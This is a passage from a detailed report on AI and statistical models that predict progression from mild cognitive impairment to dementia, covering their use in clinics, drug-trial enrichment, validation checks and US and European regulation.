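To help a patient with an uncertain prognosis, a clinic would need a model that uses the p-tau217 level to revise the risk, as van Maurik's team did with CSF results, and researchers would need to check that the revised risks are accurate. Without such a model, a doctor who sees an uncertain prediction and a positive blood test can only guess how far to raise the risk.

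### When scans and appointments are scarce

A service with 1,000 new MCI patients a year would need about 500 lumbar punctures under the Amsterdam rule, or about 310 punctures or PET scans with the Quanterix blood test. Many services cannot do this. Hazan and colleagues report that community memory clinics make most dementia diagnoses in the UK but rarely order lumbar punctures or PET scans, and that most of their clinicians have little confidence in ordering or interpreting them. Where there are too few scanners or trained staff, referred patients can wait a long time for a diagnosis or treatment.

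The blood test should be easier to provide. More than 4,500 laboratory machines in the United States can already run Roche's version, although the company has not disclosed the price (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The savings from testing fewer people are also unclear. The Amsterdam team presents its rule as a cost-efficient way to use CSF tests, but it measured only the rule's accuracy, not the costs.

Some patients cannot have the further test or do not want it. A lumbar puncture can cause headaches, is unsafe with certain bleeding disorders, and requires people to stop taking some blood thinners. Amyloid PET involves radiation and lying still for a long time.

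Hazan and colleagues discuss several alternatives. Doctors could accept the uncertainty or use detailed cognitive testing to help interpret the result, although such testing is also in short supply. A health service could offer anti-amyloid drugs only to people with a clearly positive blood test. This would require fewer scans but exclude many people who meet the amyloid requirement. In Madrid, 33 of the 93 patients with amyloid (35%) had p-tau217 levels in the middle zone.

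Another option is to wait and repeat the assessment. A decline in memory scores over a year provides new information without a scan. But nobody knows the best interval for repeating a p-tau217 test, and there is little sound evidence on how much repeat visits improve predictions. Bondade's model did better with more visits, but some of that gain may have come from the length of the records.

Waiting for a clearer prediction is reasonable when the decision is not urgent, such as how often to schedule appointments. It is a poor choice for someone who wants an anti-amyloid drug and could progress beyond the stage at which doctors can prescribe it. Patients also should not wait for a clearer prediction before arranging a power of attorney.

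### What to tell a patient who stays uncertain

Doctors should discuss the possibility of an uncertain result with patients before the test. Hazan and colleagues recommend warning patients that a blood result may be intermediate, so that they can give informed consent. The doctor can also ask whether the patient would then have a lumbar puncture or scan. A patient who would refuse both may still want the blood test, but should know that if the result is intermediate, the investigation could end there.

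Patients could easily take "intermediate" to mean mild or early disease, so the doctor should explain that the test did not show whether they have amyloid. Local figures can help, because an intermediate result need not mean an even chance of having amyloid. In Madrid, 65% of the people with intermediate results had amyloid.

An uncertain prognosis is easier to explain as a number of people. For example, a doctor could say that of 100 people with similar results, about 45 develop dementia within three years and about 55 do not. This is honest only if researchers have checked the model's predicted risks in similar patients. If a patient is very unlike the people in the training data, the doctor should instead say that the model cannot give a reliable figure for them.

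Either way, the patient should leave with a date for the next appointment. They and their family also need to know which changes mean they should come back sooner, such as new trouble paying bills or managing medicines.

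## Can the predictions be used to choose participants for drug trials?

A prediction that is too uncertain to guide one patient's care can still be useful in a drug trial, because the people selected only have to be at higher risk on average. Selecting participants by predicted risk could more than halve the number a trial has to enrol. However, the evidence so far comes from simulations and reanalyses of finished trials. Selection can also backfire if the people who decline fastest respond least to the drug.

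### Why people who stay stable make a trial larger

Suppose a trial compares how many people with MCI develop dementia on a drug and on placebo. Participants who would have stayed stable on placebo cannot show that the drug prevents dementia, but the trial still has to enrol, treat and follow them. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

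Here p₁ is the share who convert on placebo and p₂ the share who convert on the drug. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and 5% significance, which is a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. For a drug that cuts conversion by a quarter, the results are:

| | 15% convert on placebo | 30% convert on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Share who convert on the drug | 11.25% | 22.5% |
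| People per arm | 1,270 | 540 |
| Conversions in the placebo arm | 190 | 160 |
| People who take the drug but would have stayed stable anyway | 1,080 | 380 |

The two trials need similar numbers of conversions. The first has to enrol more than twice as many people to get them.

Enrolling fewer participants can mean screening more candidates. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a model with an AUC of 0.75 could raise the conversion rate from 15% to 30% by accepting the 31% of candidates with the highest predicted risk. To fill two arms of 540 people each, the trial would have to assess about 3,500 otherwise eligible people, compared with 2,540 if it took everyone. A model with an AUC of 0.90 could reach the same rate by accepting 47% of candidates, so the trial would have to assess only about 2,300.

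Most people who come forward for trials are not eligible. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (Welchman and Kourtzi, 2025) reports that 72.9% of the about 50,000 people screened for major Alzheimer's trials did not enrol. At that rate, the trial would need to screen about 13,000 people with the weaker model and 9,400 without it.

Using the predictions to choose participants could still save money. Welchman and Kourtzi's US prices for cognitive tests, PET, MRI, genetics and blood tests add up to about $9,300 per person. Giving every test to all 3,600 extra people would cost about $34 million. Enrolling 1,460 fewer participants, at the paper's estimate of $40,000 each, would save about $58 million. The net saving would be smaller if the $40,000 already includes some screening.

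Most recent trials measure decline on a scale instead of counting conversions, but they have the same problem. *Optimizing Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials with Predictive Models of Cognitive Decline* (Nallapu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 40% of people on placebo in Alzheimer's trials do not decline during the trial. If a drug can help only the other 60%, its average effect is 60% of its effect among decliners. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as one that enrolled only decliners, assuming that scores vary equally in both groups. Screening with a real model would reduce the sample size by less, because no model could exclude every non-decliner.

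### Getting the conversion rate right

A trial planned around a conversion rate that is too high will enrol too few people. *Optimized amyloid‐β PET centiloid and cognitive cutoffs predict progression* shows how easily the rate can be overestimated. Of its ADNI participants with MCI, 25.3% progressed to dementia within three years. The figure rose to 32% when the researchers excluded people who had not developed dementia but had less than three years of follow-up.

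A trial that assumed a 32% conversion rate would need about 490 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cuts conversion by a quarter. If the true rate was 25.3%, that chance would fall to 67%. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (2025) describes a similar risk for Huntington's disease, where relying on earlier estimates could leave a prevention trial too small to show that an effective drug works.

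The ADNI study also found a subgroup, defined by amyloid level and cognitive scores, in which 47.8% progressed within three years. A trial in that subgroup would need about 265 people per arm, compared with 670 per arm in the whole cohort. The rate would probably be somewhat lower in new patients, because the researchers defined the subgroup using the same data from which they calculated the rate. But the result suggests a few cut-offs may provide much of the benefit of a more complex model.

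### Who will decline and who will respond

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "enrichment" to mean choosing trial participants in whom a drug's effect is easier to detect. Its guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) describes two kinds that matter here. Prognostic enrichment selects people who are likely to get worse. Predictive enrichment selects people who are likely to respond to the drug, such as women whose breast tumours have the protein that trastuzumab targets.

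A model that predicts who will progress from MCI to dementia is prognostic. Using it to choose people at high risk lets a trial enrol fewer participants if the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone. For example, a drug that halves mortality saves five people in 100 if 10% would have died, but one in 200 if 1% would have died, so its effect is much easier to detect in the first group.

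High-risk patients sometimes respond better to treatment as well. The FDA describes a trial of enalapril in severe heart failure, in which 44% of the placebo group died within six months. The trial needed only 253 patients to show that the drug saved lives, while later trials in milder disease needed 2,000 to 4,000. The proportional benefit was also larger in the sicker patients.

The FDA names Alzheimer's disease as one in which trials could select people who decline quickly, but warns that these people may respond less to treatment. Donanemab's results suggest the same, as they were weaker when the analysis included people with high levels of tau.

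In the earlier example, selection doubled the conversion rate to 30%, and the drug cut conversion by 25%. If the drug cut conversion by only 15% in the selected group, the trial would need about 1,550 people per arm, more than the 1,270 needed with no selection and a 25% cut. Selection makes the trial smaller only if the drug cuts conversion in the selected group by more than about 17%. Before using a prognostic model, a company therefore needs some evidence that its drug works nearly as well in people at high risk.

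### Using the score without excluding anyone

A trial can also enrol everyone who is eligible and use the model's score in the analysis. The score is then a covariate, a measurement from before treatment that helps to explain why participants' outcomes differ. In one version, called prognostic covariate adjustment or PROCOVA, a model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant would do on placebo. The analysis then estimates the drug's effect from:

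outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome + unexplained variation

Treatment is coded as 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, so b is the drug's effect. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is R, adjusting for the score removes a fraction R² of the variation in outcomes, and the trial can be smaller by the same fraction.

Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) give an Alzheimer's example in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*. Most of them work for Unlearn.AI, which develops such models, so they have a commercial interest in the method. In a completed trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease, the score accounted for 15.9% of the variation in 18-month change on the 18-point CDR. For a future trial of 1,000 people, they recommend a more cautious 10% cut in the number of participants, to 900.

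The risk is small, because even if the score turned out to be useless, the trial's power would fall only from 90% to just under 87%. Researchers can also check the score partway through, without knowing who is on the drug, and enrol more people if necessary. However, on the planned trial's second main outcome, a cognitive test called the ADAS-Cog, the score removed only 4.5% of the variation at 18 months. That is too little to justify 10% fewer participants, although the trial would still have about 88% power on that outcome.

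Using the score as a covariate reduces the number of participants needed far less than selection does in the earlier example, but it excludes nobody and requires no extra screening. Because the trial assigns the drug at random, an inaccurate score does not normally bias the estimate of the drug's effect.

### The AMARANTH reanalysis

The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid. It enrolled about 2,200 people with MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, according to *Turning failure into success*. The trial ended early because the drug was not slowing cognitive decline, although it did lower amyloid. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, later used a machine-learning model to look for a group of participants who had benefited.

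The model uses amyloid on a PET scan, grey matter density in the brain's memory regions on MRI, and the APOE ε4 variant. Amyloid has the largest weight. From 256 ADNI participants, the model learned a typical profile for people who stay stable and another for people who decline. It scores a new patient by how far their results lie along the line from the stable profile to the declining one. The researchers then used ADNI data on later tau build-up to set the boundaries between "stable", "slow" and "rapid" decliners.

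The model's AUC of 0.94 in training does not show that it can predict which people with MCI will develop dementia, because the stable group had normal cognition while 139 of the 156 decliners had MCI. Also, 81 of the decliners had been diagnosed with dementia before the scan and had since improved.

Vaghari and colleagues used only pre-treatment data to classify 435 AMARANTH participants as slow decliners and 919 as rapid decliners. They left out five people classed as stable. Among the slow decliners, those on the 50 mg dose worsened 46% less on the 18-point CDR over two years than those on placebo (p = 0.016). Rapid decliners did not benefit from this dose (p = 0.80), and neither group benefited from 20 mg.

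This result is much less certain than it appears. Because the trial stopped early, only 41 slow decliners on 50 mg and 47 on placebo had a two-year CDR score. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 83% for the slowing. The researchers also compared two doses with placebo in two groups, making four comparisons, and the p-value of 0.016 is above the 0.0125 threshold that a standard correction would set. On the ADAS-Cog, the trial's main outcome, slow decliners on 50 mg worsened 39% less than those on placebo, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

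The labels "slow" and "rapid" are also doubtful. On placebo, the slow group worsened by an average of 2.21 points on the CDR and the rapid group by 2.74, and their courses did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). But the slow group started with less amyloid, more grey matter and better cognitive scores. The model may therefore have separated people more by how advanced their disease was than by how fast they would decline.

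Vaghari and colleagues also report that 60% of slow decliners on placebo had moved into the rapid group after two years, compared with 33.3% of those on 50 mg of the drug. They interpret this as further evidence that the drug slowed the disease, but some of the difference would appear even if the drug had no effect on symptoms, because the drug lowers amyloid, which has the largest weight in the score.

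The reanalysis has two strengths. The researchers built the model on data from outside the trial, so they did not fit it to the trial's results. They also tested directly whether the drug's effect on the CDR over time differed between the groups, and found that it did (p < 0.05). But they chose the trial and the analysis after the drug had failed. Welchman and Kourtzi acknowledge that the analysis was post hoc and that future trials should define the subgroups in advance. Kourtzi is also the senior author of the reanalysis.

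Vaghari and colleagues estimate that a new trial in slow decliners would need 82 people per arm for 90% power, compared with 762 without selection. This assumes the effect they found is exactly right. If the true effect is at the bottom of its confidence interval, the trial would need almost 3,000 per arm, so their result is a reason to run a new trial but a poor basis for deciding its size.

If the finding is right, it is also a reason to be cautious about the usual kind of prognostic enrichment, because a trial that enrolled only people predicted to decline rapidly would have excluded everyone who seemed to benefit.

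### Has a trial selected people this way from the start?

No Alzheimer's trial appears to have published results from participants chosen in advance by a machine-learning prognosis. Nallapu and colleagues simulated trials with data from the placebo arm of an earlier trial. *Evaluating inclusion of continuous multivariable cognitive scores for operational enrichment* also used past data, from people with amyloid but no cognitive impairment. The evidence for using model scores as covariates is also mostly retrospective. For example, Yakubu, Bogert and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating randomized clinical trials in Alzheimer’s Disease*, applied them to three completed trials.

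Trials already routinely select participants by simpler methods. *Reducing Screen Failure Rates Due to Biomarker Cut‐offs in Early AD Trials* (Tam, Laurent and Dansereau, 2025) notes that trials of anti-amyloid drugs require confirmed amyloid, and that some recent trials have also selected people by tau, which can increase the number who fail screening. A useful model would have to select participants better than these cut-offs do, not just better than random enrolment.

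Cancer researchers have already used a risk model to choose participants for a drug trial. The FDA describes a trial of tamoxifen in 13,000 women who did not have breast cancer but were at high risk of it according to a calculator called the Gail model. Tamoxifen reduced invasive breast cancer by 44%, and the FDA approved it for women at high risk according to the same calculator.

### What a wrong prediction costs in a trial

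A wrong prediction usually does less harm in a trial than in treatment. People who are wrongly excluded miss an unproven drug and can still have ordinary care. Those wrongly included face the drug's risks with no prospect of benefit during the trial, but using the model to select participants reduces the number of people in this position, from 1,080 to 380 in the earlier example.

The errors can still affect patients after the trial. A result in high-risk people may not apply to those at lower risk. The FDA notes that later trials in lower-risk patients have generally still found an effect, but often a smaller one. If a drug has serious side effects, a smaller benefit might not justify treatment.

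Smaller trials also give less information about safety. If a drug seriously harms one person in 500, a trial that treats 1,270 people with it has a 92% chance of seeing at least one case. With 540 people, the chance falls to 66%. In a trial of an anti-amyloid drug, a model that uses APOE could also raise the rate of brain swelling by selecting more ε4 carriers.

Selecting participants with a model can exclude some groups more than others. A trial that used the Amsterdam model to turn away low-risk people would have excluded mostly men, because of the gap between the sexes described earlier. A model trained on ADNI's mostly white and highly educated participants could wrongly exclude people from other backgrounds, who are already scarce in trials. Researchers should therefore compare the people the model rejects with those it accepts, and follow some of the rejected people to check whether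 they stay stable.

### What regulators accept

The FDA's enrichment guidance is final but not legally binding. It allows companies to select high-risk participants as long as they plan the selection before the trial and describe it fully, including how many people they screened and rejected. The FDA has generally approved drugs based on such trials without requiring a study in a broader population, though it may ask for one after approval. The drug's label must describe who took part.

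In 2011 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also endorsed a simple form of enrichment: using low hippocampal volume on MRI to select people for Alzheimer's trials before the dementia stage.

The FDA and EMA are both open to prognostic covariates. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 EMA opinion on PROCOVA itself and 2023 FDA guidance that recommends adjusting for measurements expected to predict the outcome. Neither document amounts to an endorsement of a particular dementia model.

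The main US document on AI is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which the agency still described as a draft in June 2026. Smith and colleagues explain that the FDA asks a company to define the question and the model's role, assess the risk, plan and run tests of the model, document the results, and decide whether the model is good enough for that role. The risk depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be.

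Smith and colleagues argue that a wrong decision about a covariate has mild consequences, because the company mainly risks running a trial that is too small. A model used to choose who can enter a trial would probably need stronger evidence, since its errors also affect whom the results apply to.

The EMA published a paper on AI in medicines development in 2024, and in January 2026 the EMA and FDA issued ten shared principles. These include matching the checks to the risk and clearly defining what a model is for, according to *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The principles are general and do not set a minimum accuracy for a model that selects trial participants.

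It is also unclear whether doctors would need the same model to prescribe a drug that succeeded in a selected group. Welchman and Kourtzi suggest using related models that replace PET scans with cheaper data, such as blood and cognitive tests. A company could test such a model during the trial by comparing whom it and the original model would select and how those people respond to the drug. Without this test, doctors might have no practical way to identify the patients the drug was shown to help.

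## What checks should a clinic require before it relies on a prediction?

Before relying on a model's dementia predictions, a clinic should audit the published evidence, look for tests on patients outside the group used to develop the model, and run the model on its own patients without acting on the results. It should then find out how doctors use the predictions and whether patients benefit, and keep monitoring the model after adoption. The later steps take longer and affect people's care, so a model that fails an early step should go no further. No model that predicts conversion from MCI to dementia appears to have passed all these checks, including one that US regulators authorised in 2024.

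### Auditing the published evidence

The audit requires only the papers about the model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the bias checklist that Vermeulen and colleagues used for their review. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, and both sets cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. The answers about testing matter more to a clinic, because a model built with poor methods can still do well in a sound test.

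The checklist also covers applicability, which is whether a study's patients, measurements and outcome match the intended use. A study can be free of bias and still not be applicable. For example, a study that excluded people who had had a stroke provides little evidence of how well predictions would work in a clinic where many patients have had one.

A companion standard, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), sets out what a paper on a prediction model should report. A paper can meet this standard by fully describing a badly designed study, so a clinic needs to check both the design and the reporting.

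A clinic should not adopt a model if a flaw such as data leakage could explain its reported accuracy, or if the paper leaves out too much to tell. Under this rule, none of the 62 studies in Vermeulen and colleagues' review would support adoption, since all had a high risk of bias. Some of those models may still work, but they would need retesting.

### How many patients an outside test needs

A clinic should look for external validation in at least two cohorts, one of them similar to its own patients. Many external validations are too small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb of at least 100 people who had the outcome and 100 who did not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached similar numbers in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable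 prognostic model* by repeatedly drawing samples from a large dataset and testing six models on them.

A test needs about 330 people to include 100 converters if 30% of patients convert, and about 670 if 15% do. An AUC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82 with 100 converters and 100 non-converters, and about 0.70 to 0.80 with 200 of each.

Calibration is harder to measure. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for hospital patients with covid-19. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves' estimates of the actual risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. A test of this size can easily give the wrong impression of a model, whether the model is good or bad.

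Riley and colleagues prefer calculating the required sample size for each model to using a rule of thumb. Researchers enter the expected outcome rate, the expected AUC and the spread of predicted risks, then choose how narrow the confidence intervals must be. The rule is still useful as a first check. By that rule, INTERCEPTOR, in which 85 people developed Alzheimer's dementia, would be slightly too small even to test an existing model.

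A clinic should not adopt a model that fails to beat a simple alternative, such as age plus a memory test, in the same patients. It should also reject a model whose net benefit, at the thresholds the clinic would use, is no better than that of acting on everyone or on nobody. Poor calibration alone is less serious, provided the clinic has enough local data to correct it.

### Testing the model without showing the results

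The next step is a silent trial, in which the clinic runs the model on its current patients and records the predictions without using them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* points out that this stage has received less attention than building models or formally evaluating them in care. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines for silent trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

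Within weeks, the clinic can see how many patients lack a required test, how many scans the software rejects, how often the model gives an answer, and whether the average predicted risk is close to the local rate of conversion to dementia. Measuring accuracy takes much longer. A clinic with 200 new MCI patients a year, 30% of whom develop dementia within three years, needs almost two years to recruit 100 patients who will develop it and another three to learn who they are.

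Testing the model on old records can shorten the wait to see who develops dementia, if the clinic uses only what doctors knew at the time. However, those records may come from older scanners and blood tests. A smaller test can still catch a serious failure, but its estimate of accuracy will be imprecise. If 30 of 100 patients develop dementia, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.75 runs from about 0.64 to 0.86.

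During the silent test, a clinic should also check four things that a single accuracy figure hides:

- **Subgroups.** *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* includes checks for bias across demographic groups at this stage. Few clinics will have the 60 or so converters per group that this requires, so most will have to pool their data or ask the developer for results.
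- **Missing inputs.** The clinic can delete the spinal fluid result of patients who have one and run the model again. If many patients move to another risk group and the model does not flag them as uncertain, it should not be used without that test.
- **Unusual patients.** The orthopaedic guide recommends testing with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal. A memory clinic could use records from people with epilepsy, head injuries or very little schooling, and see whether the model still gives confident answers.
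- **Flagged cases.** The flagged predictions should be wrong more often than the others. To detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 20%, a clinic needs about 80 flagged and 80 unflagged patients with known outcomes.

If the unflagged predictions are no more accurate than the flagged ones, the clinic should not use the flags to decide whom to refer. If the whole model does no better than the simple alternative, the clinic should not rely on its predictions.

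### What happens when doctors use the tool

A model that passes a silent test may still not improve doctors' judgement. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, DECIDE-AI is the reporting standard for early studies in live care and covers safety and how people use the system. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the DECIDE-AI checklist, which calls for researchers to describe the intended users, where the system fits into care and what effect it should have on patients.

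Simonsen, Mattila and colleagues (2012), in *Application of the predictad software tool to predict progression*, gave three clinicians the records of 140 ADNI participants with MCI. The PredictAD software combined scans, spinal fluid results and test scores in one display. The clinicians' accuracy in predicting progression rose from 62.6% to 70.0% as they saw more of the data in the software, but was only 63.2% when they saw the same data on paper. The display therefore seems to have helped, although the clinicians never met the patients.

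A later version, PredictND, had a more realistic test. Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, enrolled patients at four European memory clinics, including 199 with MCI. A doctor predicted each patient's future diagnosis, then did so again with the tool, typically about four weeks later. Another clinician, who did not know the predictions, made the follow-up diagnosis. Over an average of 1.6 years, 63 of the people with MCI developed dementia. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers:

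| Who made the prediction | Converters found (of 63) | False alarms (of 136) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 42 | 46 | 66% |
| Doctors with the tool | 36 | 39 | 67% |
| Tool alone | 46 | 52 | 65% |

Predicting that nobody would develop dementia would have been right for 68% of patients. Doctors' accuracy was almost the same with the tool as without it, but their errors changed. With the tool, they raised seven fewer false alarms but missed six more people who went on to develop dementia. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision the prediction is used to make.

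The study gives evidence that doctors sometimes trusted the tool too much and sometimes too little. They changed their prediction for 31 of the people with MCI, and 15 of those changes were from right to wrong. Across all 429 patients, who included people with memory complaints but normal test results, changes from right to wrong were more common when the tool gave a high score.

Yet doctors also overruled the tool when it was most reliable. It gave 203 patients a very high or very low score. Going by the published percentages, 18 of them got worse. The tool alone identified 14 of these 18, with four false alarms, while doctors using it identified 11, with eight false alarms. Bruun and colleagues conclude that the doctors could have trusted these scores more, but 18 patients is a small number to base that advice on.

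The tool was right for 96% of patients with extreme scores but, by subtraction, for only about 64% of those with middle scores. This is a good sign that middle scores identify the harder cases, but many of the easy cases were probably people without MCI.

Doctors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the MCI group, their average confidence with the tool was 62 out of 100 for correct predictions and 61 for incorrect ones. *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* reports that a separate study of PredictND for diagnosis, with 747 patients, also found higher confidence but no significant change in accuracy.

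Short follow-up can make a good prediction count as an error. A 76-year-old woman had a score of 0.51, almost exactly in the middle, and her doctor changed the prediction from stable MCI to Alzheimer's dementia. The study counted the change as a mistake because she still had MCI at two years, but a year later she had dementia.

Evidence from other areas of medicine is no clearer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI tools only sometimes improved clinicians' decisions. The encouraging experiment with CEREBRA involved only six doctors and used past cases.

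A new study of doctors should include at least 100 converters, so that the margin of error on the share of converters doctors identify is about nine percentage points, rather than about 12 with the 63 in PredictND. The study should also have some doctors review cases a second time without the tool, since a second look alone may change their minds. A clinic should not adopt a tool if it makes doctors more confident without making them more accurate, or if doctors using it miss more converters and nothing else improves enough to compensate.

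### Do patients do better?

A randomised trial would compare patients whose doctors see the predictions with patients whose doctors do not. No published trial appears to have done this for predictions of progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia. Such trials are rare across medical AI. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 US-authorised devices to registered prospective trials, and that only three devices had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

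Newer dementia tools are at an earlier stage. The European PREDICTOM project uses AI to decide which older adults should have further tests, and by May 2026 it had sorted 1,180 participants by risk. PREDICTOM's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia* reports that adding a cognitive model identified 28% more people as at raised risk. The team does not know whether those extra people have the disease, because it has not yet compared the results with p-tau217 or spinal fluid tests.

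*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want to improve and work backwards. For MCI, dementia is a poor outcome to use in a trial. Suppose seeing the predictions led doctors to treat an extra 10% of patients, and treatment lowered those patients' three-year risk of dementia from 50% to 38%. Conversion in the whole group would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. If 30% would otherwise convert, the trial would need over 22,000 people per arm.

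A trial needs far fewer people if it measures an outcome that a prediction can change more directly. For example, it would need about 390 people per arm to show that predictions raise the share of patients who arrange a power of attorney from 40% to 50%. The trial should also count cases of distress, unnecessary lumbar punctures and brain swelling caused by treatment. If the main outcome does not improve, or these harms outweigh the gain, the clinic should not use the predictions for that purpose.

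Two further reporting standards apply at this stage. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan, including how staff will handle the system's inputs and outputs. CONSORT-AI covers the final report, which should include an analysis of the cases the system got wrong.

### Monitoring after adoption

A clinic should monitor the model's inputs and predictions as well as patient outcomes, because outcomes can take years to reveal a fault. If a fault appears in 2027, the clinic cannot fully check a three-year prediction made that year until 2030. If the clinic sees 50 patients a quarter and the model normally flags 30% of them as uncertain, chance alone would usually put the number flagged between 9 and 21. A count of 25 would be a reason to look for a cause.

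The most likely cause is a change in how the clinic measures something. Lombardo and colleagues avoided this problem in INTERCEPTOR through unusual effort. They sent all spinal fluid samples to one laboratory, checked the quality of every MRI scan with software, trained staff at all 19 clinics and spent about ten months verifying the data. A clinic that applies the Italian formula to results from another laboratory or different brain-measuring software could calculate a different risk for the same patient.

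Before switching to a new assay, a clinic can test stored samples with both the old and the new one. Before switching scanners, it can scan a few dozen volunteers on both machines, and before switching software, it can process a few dozen stored scans with both programs. If the change moves more than a few people across a decision threshold, the clinic should stop using the predictions until someone has adjusted the model. The same applies when the developer releases a new version of the model.

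Once a year, the clinic should compare predicted risks with what happened to patients whose prediction period has ended, including those who left its care. It should also review serious errors individually, because a patient who was discharged after a low predicted risk and returned with advanced dementia matters more than a small fall in the AUC.

### How treatment makes correct predictions look wrong

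Anti-amyloid drugs complicate this comparison. Most of the models were trained on data from people followed before lecanemab was approved in 2023, so they predict what happens without these drugs. If a clinic treats its highest-risk patients and the drug works, fewer of them will develop dementia than the model predicted.

In an example with 1,000 patients, a model that is perfectly calibrated without treatment gives 300 of them a risk of 50% and the other 700 a risk of 15%. If nobody had treatment, 150 of the first group and 105 of the second would convert. If the clinic treats all 300 high-risk patients with the hypothetical drug from earlier, which lowers a 50% risk to about 38%, only about 115 of them convert. The model then appears to overestimate risk, and its AUC falls from 0.69 to 0.64, although every prediction was correct when the doctor saw it.

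Recalibrating on these patients could then do harm. The updated model would predict 38%, the risk with treatment, for the next patient of this kind. A doctor who treats only above 40% would withhold the drug, leaving the patient with a 50% risk.

A prediction can also influence the diagnosis used to check it. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may examine the patient more often and diagnose dementia sooner, or interpret a borderline case as dementia. The follow-up diagnosis should therefore come from someone who has not seen the prediction, as in the PredictND study.

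The clinic should record who starts treatment, when and why. To check the model, it can then combine the predicted risk without treatment with the drug's effect in randomised trials, and compare the result with what happened. This requires a good estimate of how much the drugs reduce conversion to dementia, which the main trials were not designed to provide. Checking the model only in untreated patients is not enough, because they differ from treated patients: many have no amyloid, cannot safely take the drug or did not want it. For now, treatment probably distorts the check only slightly in most places, because the drugs' effects are modest and few people with MCI take them.

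### The law at the end of 2026

One product, Darmiyan's BrainSee, is authorised in the United States to predict conversion. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 for people aged 55 to 95 with MCI that affects memory. It uses an MRI scan, age, sex, the MMSE and the CDR to produce a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a patient resembles people who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years. The score is not a probability of developing dementia, so a doctor cannot compare it directly with an action threshold.

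The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *BrainSee* reproduces, describes a test of BrainSee on past records from 198 people. It identified 86 of the 118 who developed dementia and wrongly flagged three of the 80 who did not, so 97% of its positive predictions were right. The lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 65%, below the company's target of 70%. The FDA accepted this because patients who were falsely reassured would probably stay in follow-up, but they might not at a clinic that discharges people with low scores.

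The 97% figure for correct positive predictions is also likely to be too high for ordinary use. The test left out 209 eligible people whose outcome was unknown, mostly because they had not completed five years. People who convert have a known outcome as soon as they do, while those who stay stable have to keep attending for all five years. The exclusions therefore helped raise the conversion rate in the test group to 60%. If none of the 209 had converted, the rate would have been 29%, and about 89% of positive predictions would be right. If the specificity were also at the bottom of its confidence interval, 79% would be right.

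About 90% of the test patients were white, and only seven were Black. The FDA therefore required a further study after authorisation. That study must include people from minority groups, people with less education, people with other illnesses and patients from community clinics. It must also follow what happens to patients who get a wrong result. In a usability test with 15 doctors, users misunderstood the score or the product's purpose three times.

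BrainSee's authorisation created a legal category for software of this kind. Makers of similar products must test them on independent data from representative patients, show that users understand the results and warn doctors not to rely on the software alone. Another product, BR[AI]N, has an FDA "breakthrough" designation, according to King's College London's *FDA granted Breakthrough Device Designation for AI-powered technology that predicts Alzheimer's disease*. That designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the product to be sold.

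US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from these rules, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a model that reads MRI scans remains a regulated device. A model that uses only age and memory scores might qualify if doctors can review the basis for its output themselves.

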